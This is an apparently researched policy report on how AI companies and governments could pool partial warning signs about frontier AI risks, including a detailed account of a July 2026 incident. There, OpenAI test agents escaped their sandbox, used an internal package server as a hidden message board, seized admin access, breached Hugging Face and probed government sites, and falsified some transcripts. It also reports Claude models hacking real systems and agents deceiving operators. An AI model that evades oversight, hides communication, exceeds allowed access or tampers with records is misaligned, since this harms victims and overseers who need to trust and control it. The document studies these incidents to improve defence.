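# How rival AI companies and states could pool private warning signs about frontier AI

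## What a partial warning sign is, and why its holder keeps it back

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the models can now help with cyberattacks, weapons engineering or biological research that could make a disease worse. The companies test their models for these abilities and monitor how customers use them, while governments track the same dangers through their intelligence services. Cloud companies, independent testers and victims of attacks have other evidence.

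A partial warning sign is evidence held by one party that suggests a danger but is too weak to justify action on its own. Often no single company or state sees enough to act, but several partial signs together may be strong enough. Combining them requires contributors (the companies, states or individuals that pass a warning sign to others) and a hub (the body or system that receives and combines the signs). The contributors here are commercial rivals, in some cases rival states, and they have sensible reasons to keep quiet.

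### The signals and who holds them

Developers hold most of the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested, among other things, whether models could find people from fragmentary information and engineer drones to strike a moving target. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models did what only a few highly trained specialists could do before. Such a result shows that a model has a capability, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried to use it. Hersman (2026) similarly cautions in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that a benchmark on which frontier models outscored 94% of expert virologists measured knowledge, which is not enough to make a weapon.

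Outside evaluators hold results too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the research group METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information on how each company used and monitored them.

A misuse pattern across accounts is harder to see, because most of its pieces look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a freelance team that used the company's Claude models to build software for drones that would choose and attack targets with no human decision. Investigators tied nine accounts to the team, and eight of those accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to seek goods with military uses through intermediaries. Each request, for a price quote or a list of suppliers, looked "individually mundane".

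A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers find them in testing and in their own offices. Anthropic's own risk report includes a mild example, in which the model Opus 4.6 on rare occasions sent emails that nobody had authorised (SOFX, *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*, 2026). Such an email may be harmless, but a model that acted without authorisation while controlling servers or payments could do a lot of damage. METR's report documents 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving their operators, according to the count in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

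Stolen credentials leave traces with several parties at once. Anthropic found that a criminal collective had taken one organisation's API keys (the strings that let a program use a paid AI service) from its software vendors, and had used one key for about three weeks to attack others. During those weeks the AI provider saw what looked like a paying customer, the vendor had a break-in, and the key's owner had, at most, some usage it could not explain. One member of the collective searched for more credentials from ten machines rented from Amazon's cloud, so a cloud host could have held some of the evidence too. Victims also keep evidence, as Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, did after the intrusion of July 2026.

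States also hold intelligence reports, which they seldom share. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the order to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *Fable 5被封禁前24小时* (张), written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback and that the National Security Agency then assessed its findings.

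Companies and governments each have information the other lacks. Hersman expects that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous capabilities will remain classified. Anthropic expects that AI providers will still see real-world use that even governments cannot observe.

### What pooling adds

Suppose that one actor is splitting a weapons project across four AI providers. Before anyone examines the evidence, the odds that this is happening are 1 to 99, a chance of 1%. Each provider then finds something with a likelihood ratio of 4, which means that the finding is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A pattern of requests that turns up in 40% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones would have that ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, tells the hub to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of each independent finding:

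posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × ratio 4

| Findings the hub counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One provider | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| Two providers | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| Three providers | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| Four providers | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| Four providers, and a fifth that looked and found nothing | 128 to 99 | 56% |

No provider has grounds to do much at 4%, but at 72% somebody should at least open an investigation. The whole gain comes from the multiplication, since no provider has learned anything new about its own customers.

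The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all four providers are repeating one tip, the hub has one finding with a ratio of 4, and the right answer is still about 4%. Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one original source reaches the hub by several routes and the hub counts it as several. In the case of the June order, a hub that logged one warning from Amazon and another from the National Security Agency would have counted a single finding twice, unless the agency had tested the flaw itself.

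Reports can also be partly dependent. Two providers may have flagged the same user because both bought the same list of suspicious addresses, or because a harmless habit, such as a student pasting the same coursework into four chatbots, looks odd to every provider. If each report after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.5 instead of 4, the four together give odds of 13.5 to 99, or a 12% probability, compared with 72% if they were independent. To tell these cases apart, the hub has to know where each report came from, which many contributors want to hide.

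The fifth provider's empty search is also evidence, though companies rarely think to share such results. Suppose that an actor who spreads work this widely would leave traces with the fifth provider about half the time, and that an innocent explanation would leave none. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 0.5 and halves the odds. If a hub receives reports only from companies that found something, it will increasingly overestimate the threat. The hub also needs to know that the fifth provider really looked. Some business customers buy a service under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, so finding nothing about those customers means very little.

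The result also depends on the prior probability. If the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, the same four findings bring the probability to only 2.5%, so a hub that searches all users will raise far more false alarms than one that starts with cases already under suspicion. The hub must also establish that the four findings concern the same actor, which usually takes a shared detail such as an address, a payment card or a phrase.

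The premise is realistic enough. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that testing models one at a time misses misuse that combines several. On one harmful task, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a real case in which a Russian-speaking actor, apparently after money, broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The actor used one commercial AI provider as its main source of planning and tools, and a second for help inside networks it had already breached. Amazon's investigators reconstructed this from files the actor had left on an open server, and saw no sign that the campaign used Amazon's own infrastructure.

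Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that ran its chat personas on Claude and took its reply suggestions and pictures from other companies' models. No single exchange with Claude revealed the fraud. A case closer to the weapons example involves a reseller that served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The reseller built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. That competitor would have received the sensitive requests without the history of refusals that made them suspicious. These cases show that evidence can be split between companies, although neither is a weapons project divided four ways and the likelihood ratios in the example are invented.

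### What a contributor may lose

A warning can reveal commercial secrets, since the details of an evaluation show what an unreleased model can do and how its developer tests it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes a developer that aims to tell governments about grave unmitigated risks, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". The graders gave that policy 50% for information sharing and criticized vague words such as "may" and "aim to".

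Sharing a warning sign can also expose a company to legal risk. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share AI threat information. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what the law allows has a similar effect. A written warning to a rival also creates a dated record that the company knew of the problem.

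The terms METR offered companies show how much they fear for their reputations. Any company could silently withdraw before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had disclosed, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final public report. Four rivals agreed to share information on these terms with a body that does not compete with them. They would presumably want stricter terms before showing the same material to each other.

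Sharing a warning may also expose who supplied it or how they learned of it. Keeping these hidden is called source protection. For a state, the source may be an informant or an intercepted call. A company more often needs to hide which user behaviour it relies on for detection, because attackers adapt once they know. Anthropic watched a Russian espionage group use AI agents to check whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer flagged it.

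Finally, the contributor gives up control of an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. A description of how a user nearly got dangerous help from a model could show someone else how to get it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* includes a plan to distribute tools that the Forum considers too sensitive to publish. When Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research, it said it was withholding the institutions, the countries and the specific agents or techniques, partly to protect the scientists, whom it did not accuse of meaning harm.

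Lawmakers can ease worries about liability, and a careful hub can ease those about embarrassment. But even a perfectly public-spirited company with legal immunity would still have the worries about methods and hazards.

### Distrust of the hub, of other members and of the evidence

Fear of loss depends on who is listening, and the events of June 2026 gave companies several separate reasons for suspicion.

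The hub may use a warning against those it concerns. Amazon's finding reached the White House on a Thursday, and by Friday evening officials had issued an order that took two products off the market. Access returned on 30 June. Hersman, who favours closer ties between government and the AI companies, calls the process a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and thinks the seemingly punitive use of government power has left trust low. This precedent may discourage a company from telling officials about a bad test result of its own.

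A company may also worry about fellow members. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic while also developing its own models. According to 张, Amazon only answered a question from the government. A member may still conclude that whatever a peer learns about the member's models can reach a regulator, and that a peer may gain as a result.

The third suspicion is that a submission is false or less serious than its author claims. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order and found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports that Sacks publicly blamed the company for leaving the weakness in place. The two sides had roughly the same finding but disagreed about how serious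 it was. A hub that suspects exaggeration has to give the evidence less weight, which weakens the pooled warning. With ratios of 2 instead of 4, the four providers in the worked example bring the probability to only 14%.

The remedies for these suspicions conflict. Hiding contributors' names eases their fear of the hub and of other members, but it also makes their submissions harder to check and removes the means of spotting circular reporting.

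### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which follow different rules, though people often use the first term for everything that happens after someone notices a problem. Information sharing in the strict sense is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust, and its purpose is to learn before harm occurs. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a designated authority that a qualifying event has taken place, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, normally with the affected developer in the lead.

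The reseller case shows how closely responding, sharing and incident reporting are related. Anthropic responded by banning the accounts in May 2026 and working with partners to take down the networks that had evaded its regional blocks. It also shared what it had found with the affected AI companies and government authorities. If a statute had listed such a discovery as a reportable event, Anthropic's message to the authorities would have been an incident report, with a deadline and perhaps a penalty for missing it. The operator was back within days, so the response had to continue regardless of what anyone had shared.

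A partial warning sign almost always suits voluntary sharing better than mandatory reporting, because reporting rules need a threshold and evidence too weak to justify action will usually fall below it. The Forum argues that near misses and early signals therefore belong in voluntary channels, and that very broad reporting duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones and make companies wary of volunteering anything. It adds that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing scheme can itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would bear such duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The point about thresholds holds regardless, but companies may still not volunteer what the law doesn't require them to report. The Forum's members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and the slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response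 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) state that the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### Four designs for the hub

An industry sharing centre, modelled on the American Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), lets firms in one sector exchange information about security threats. A fusion centre is a government office that combines intelligence from agencies that do not normally share it, and Hersman wants one for AI threats that would also work with the AI companies. A neutral body with no power to punish can take confidential reports and pass on the lessons after de-identification, which removes anything that would reveal the contributor or the people in the report. Secure multi-party computation is a form of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result, such as the 72% in the worked example, without showing each other their inputs.

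## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated for several days without knowing that they were looking into the same event.

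Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The outside investigators OpenAI invited did not check its account of which employees knew what.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally to provide software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed.

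On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and the next day responders opened a security incident. This time they found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not yet know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new board.

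The alert of 27 June may have caused so little concern because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test can look like it is doing its job. The alert would have looked more serious to anyone who also knew about the internet access in May. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

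OpenAI did send one warning promptly. On 6 July, a day after opening the incident, it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had used to gain administrator control. Software companies have long-established customs for such notices, which go to the one party that can repair the product. OpenAI could also describe the flaw without revealing much about its own models. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes later credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. But from 8 July the agents used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had reported on 6 July, so the warning did not help Hugging Face.

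### Two investigations of one break-in

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion within days, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

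On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials, but the company still did not connect it to the Hugging Face intrusion. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

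These shared details let OpenAI connect the two cases that day, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible.

### Which gaps an exchange between firms could have closed

The longest delays were inside OpenAI. The team made its observation in late May, about 40 days before the incident of 5 July, and the first alert came eight days before the incident. An exchange between firms could not have shortened either delay, because a company cannot share warnings that its own security leaders have not heard.

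OpenAI's remedies are internal. The company later found that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running such monitors on these evaluations. Under its new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

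The gap between the two companies lasted from 16 to 20 July, and an exchange could have eliminated most of it. If Hugging Face had shown OpenAI the server's name on 16 July, someone at OpenAI would presumably have recognised it at once, although Hugging Face may not have found the name by then. Their contact on 17 July suggests that being in touch is not enough, because they were dealing with each other as customer and supplier, and OpenAI had no reason yet to offer technical details for comparison. Hugging Face is also not one of the six companies that share information through the Frontier Model Forum.

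Closing that four-day gap might have protected OpenAI, whose agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on 19 July. It would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, where the intrusion was over by 13 July.

A warning in May could have done more. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training workload used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But if the team that noticed the disallowed internet access had traced it to the repository and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had six weeks to prepare. A company has to understand its own evidence before it can share this kind of warning.

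Other firms' systems also held traces of the agents' activity. From 9 July, two days before the break-in, the agents were using the outside storage account and an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal. An exchange would have had nothing to pool if nobody at those firms noticed these traces.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. No one had arranged for this to happen, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. The company checked 141,006 runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, and by the second it had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations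 on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents was in April, so about three months had passed without anyone making the connection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The cause differed from OpenAI's. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models were told in their prompt that it was not. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

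In another case, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. PyPI had evidence of an attack, and Anthropic had the transcript that explained it, but nobody connected the two until the review.

OpenAI's disclosure plainly prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic knew where to look from a general description of the failure, so OpenAI did not have to reveal anything sensitive. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, yet the search began with a public announcement. Had OpenAI described its May observation to other developers in early June, Anthropic might have found its April incident weeks sooner and perhaps avoided any later incidents.

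However, a public warning does not reach everyone in time. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran evaluations in which agents again acted against real people and organisations. Willison quotes the Institute's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts. The Institute knows of no harm from any of them. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the Institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. The Institute published the case on 4 August, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI disclosed two further incidents of its own the same day.

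### What the invited investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days on site and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers.

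They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts. A hub that relies on a developer's logs would have to account for such tampering.

The investigation revealed much less about who knew what. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although the researchers say that the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting it.

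### The attempts on government websites

Transluce, an outside non-profit research lab, found a different set of events without being invited to investigate. It searched urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats and had kept public records of requests from agents looking up ordinary facts. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, including attempts to hack three providers of public data. A week later the same group reported attempts to hack American and Canadian government sites, which it had found partly through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive.

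The table counts each delay from the last day of the attempt.

| Target | Date of attempt | First known report | Delay | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Transluce, 23 September | 120 days | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public data platform | 28 May | Transluce, 23 September | 118 days | Shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, 30 September | 113 days | Similar tactics, no confident attribution |
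| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce to the department, 25 September | 100 days | Tags beginning "oai" in over 10,000 requests |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Transluce, 23 September | 94 days | Shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Australian agency holding Medicare data | June | OpenAI to the government, 10 September | At least 72 days | OpenAI acknowledged it |

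The first five attempts appear to have failed, but Transluce cannot rule out that others succeeded because its records are incomplete. According to the Australian government, the intrusion at the agency with Medicare data succeeded and the agents obtained non-public information. The government said it had heard nothing from OpenAI until 10 September (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

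Transluce's case for attribution is indirect. It links the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that had filled a German wiki with messages and that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Nolan's article links the attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which goes beyond what Transluce wrote. Transluce's researchers are fairly confident that agents were using the scanning service by 6 March, but much less confident about similar traces from November 2025. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) gives better evidence for the American site, where the requests matched a question in a public benchmark of web research. Four days before Transluce published that evidence, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had interacted with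 several US government sites in unexpected ways.

It is unclear how long OpenAI knew about the agents' activity on the German wiki before outsiders made it public in September. A moderator of the wiki discovered the agents' messages in June and began deleting them. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees visited the site after the activity had stopped, so somebody at the company knew before the public did, though perhaps not before July. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters counted more than ten other sites that the agents had used to communicate, and write that OpenAI kept the matter quiet for months.

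An exchange limited to AI companies would not have reached the moderator or the agencies. It could still have helped with attribution, because a developer can check a suspicious request against its own logs, which outsiders usually cannot check. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes an October post about agents that searched historical newspapers, and the post is marked "Model and operator unknown".

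## The case for industry sharing centres: the record in cybersecurity

American banks have pooled warnings about hackers since 1999, and many other industries now do something similar. They mostly use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which are usually non-profits that the firms in one sector run and pay for. AI companies could set up their own ISAC or join an existing one.

Supporters of sharing centres point out that competitors often face the same attackers. A gang that has broken into one bank will usually try the next with the same tools, so the first bank's security staff know what the second bank's staff should look for. Members can act on a warning within hours, without waiting for an official to declassify or approve it. They will also admit more to one another than to a regulator who could fine them.

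Complaints about a government-run alternative give this case some support. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, runs a partnership with companies. Members of the partnership complained that it was slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

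### How a report moves through an ISAC

The model dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on protecting critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, banking and telecommunications. Private firms owned most of these systems, so the government saw little of the attacks on them. The directive told officials to encourage the owners to create an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and left its design largely to them. It suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and described a technical body with no regulatory or police role. The directive called for a single centre, but industries built their own. Financial firms opened FS-ISAC in 1999, and technology companies soon followed with IT-ISAC.

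Suppose a bank finds malware sending data from an employee's laptop to an unfamiliar internet address. The bank sends FS-ISAC the address, a digital fingerprint of the malicious file and a description of the email that carried it. It can put its name on the report so that other members can call with questions. It can also withhold its name so that competitors do not learn of the break-in, though fully de-identifying the report takes further steps.

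The bank then chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how far recipients may pass the report on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
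| GREEN | The wider community of peers and partners, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, although a centre can write them into its membership agreement. They also govern only who sees a report, so a recipient who obeys the RED label can still use the information to plan their company's next product.

The centre's analysts compare the report with others. If the address belongs to a popular cloud service, they can prevent a false alarm. If two more banks have seen the same address, the analysts can tell members that a campaign is under way. They send an alert with the evidence, a judgement of how serious the threat is and some advice. Member banks block the address, search their logs for earlier contact with it and report what they find. Software can do much of this because the industry has common formats for describing threats.

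Members normally pay for the service, and larger ones pay more. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments, has five price tiers based on a member's budget. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the annual fee for the cheapest tier, for members with budgets under $25 million, is rising by $500, to $1,495, and that fees for the other tiers are rising by between $1,500 and $12,495. A state can pay to cover only its own agencies or all its local governments as well.

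### Automated Indicator Sharing

Private ISACs do not have to publish audits of their results. The most detailed official record covers a government system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. AIS sends indicators, which are technical clues such as a malicious address or file, from machine to machine in real time. The service is free and hides who supplied each indicator. Its users include federal agencies, companies, foreign partners and some ISACs. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited it every two years.

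The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

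The volume of indicators shared has depended very little on the number of participants. In 2021 half the participants left, but volume fell by only 18%. The next year participation fell by 10% and volume by 92%, mostly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing. The auditors did not name the agency, but The Record reports that it had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research.

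The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on what its customers shared. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies.

Even the total of 10.3 million is probably inflated. It adds together separate collections, and the platform accounts for about 4.4 million indicators in each of the two large ones, very likely the same indicators counted twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not much above the year before.

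An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), found that CISA did not know how much it was sharing. CISA reported that volume had grown by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but its staff had no direct access to the databases and gave the auditors contradictory diagrams of how the data flowed. Officials said that AIS could not confirm how many distinct indicators it had shared. A hub that cannot count distinct indicators would struggle to catch circular reporting.

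The information was also poor in quality. The auditors interviewed three federal agencies and five other participants, who generally said that it was not consistently useful. Most indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do, and some turned out to be harmless. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies likewise found that much of the data included no explanation of why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. A company that blocks an address because of such an indicator may cut off a legitimate service, and after a few such mistakes its staff will trust the feed less.

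To fix this, CISA introduced a version of AIS in March 2022 with more room for context and a score that shows whether other sources corroborate an indicator. The score is less useful if those sources all bought the same list. In the 2025 audit, CISA officials reported that users were bothered less by the volume of data than by the difficulty of finding what applied to their own sector, and that some preferred sector-specific data. AIS had no collections for individual sectors.

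Supporters of industry centres can fairly blame some of this record on the government. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run and had 105 direct participants in 2024. A private centre with paying members would have had more reason to recruit participants and track what it shared, and a sector's own analysts could have supplied the missing context.

Privately run sharing centres would still have the model's other faults. Any voluntary hub may come to depend on a few contributors while the rest free-ride, taking more than they give. Federal agencies were reluctant to share outside their own circle even though, unlike AI companies, they do not compete for customers. Sharing context also conflicts with protecting sources, because the details that make an indicator useful, such as who was attacked and how, often identify the victim.

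### MS-ISAC after the loss of federal money

The federal government had funded MS-ISAC for more than two decades, and state and local governments joined for free. The funding ended on 30 September 2025, as StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reports. The government cited overlap with other federal programmes and changed priorities, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

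MS-ISAC's membership fell by more than half after it started charging a fee. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 states, two territories and about 2,700 local bodies, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. More than ten thousand local governments had left. Some could not afford the fee, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year.

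The number of paying members understates the centre's reach, because one statewide purchase can cover many local governments, and the Texas membership covers more than 6,000 public bodies. MS-ISAC says it still collects enough data to produce good intelligence, and it offers discounted or free membership to governments in severe difficulty. But the small towns and school districts that have dropped out are probably the ones least able to defend themselves.

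Federal grant rules made matters worse. The emergency management agency FEMA first forbade states to spend cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC's services. In July 2026 it allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several together (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). The non-profit that runs MS-ISAC has told governments that grants can go towards membership too, but its announcement is undated and may have come before or after FEMA's July change (Center for Internet Security, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore the annual funding (DiMolfetta, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*, 2026).

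A fee of a few thousand dollars would not drive frontier AI developers out of a sharing centre, but it would be a problem for universities, small testing groups and volunteer-run websites, some of which held evidence about OpenAI's agents in 2026. If the centre wanted to include them, a sponsor would have to cover their fees, and that sponsor could withdraw.

### How much evidence of success there is

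The audits mostly count indicators and participants, so they provide little evidence of whether sharing prevented any attacks. The 2022 audit does give one example of useful sharing. After intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks, shared indicators led CISA and a military cyber unit to analyse the malware and trace its origins. The auditors did not say whether this sharing also stopped a later attack or whether the indicators had come through AIS.

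For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants for their views of the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they called it useful and effective. Participants that found it useless had less reason to reply, and many had presumably already left.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a joint review by seven inspectors general, concluded that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, though its main purpose was to check whether agencies followed the law. It also records that CISA gave up sharing classified indicators with companies after deciding that the technology and staff costs outweighed any assumed success. This counts against the view that access to secret intelligence is the main thing a government can offer a sharing centre.

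More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible AI security projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They placed information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's researchers work for the testing firm Irregular, but sharing centres are not among the recommendations they say would benefit its business. The ranking shows that informed people want such a system, but it does not measure whether existing ones work.

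A better test would compare similar organisations inside and outside a centre. But organisations with strong security teams are more likely to join, so members would probably suffer less harm even if the alerts were worthless. The funding cut to MS-ISAC may let researchers avoid this problem. Thousands of local governments lost their membership at about the same time, many for budget reasons, and researchers could compare the harm they suffered with the harm in similar places whose state bought membership for all its local governments.

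### The dispute over an AI-ISAC

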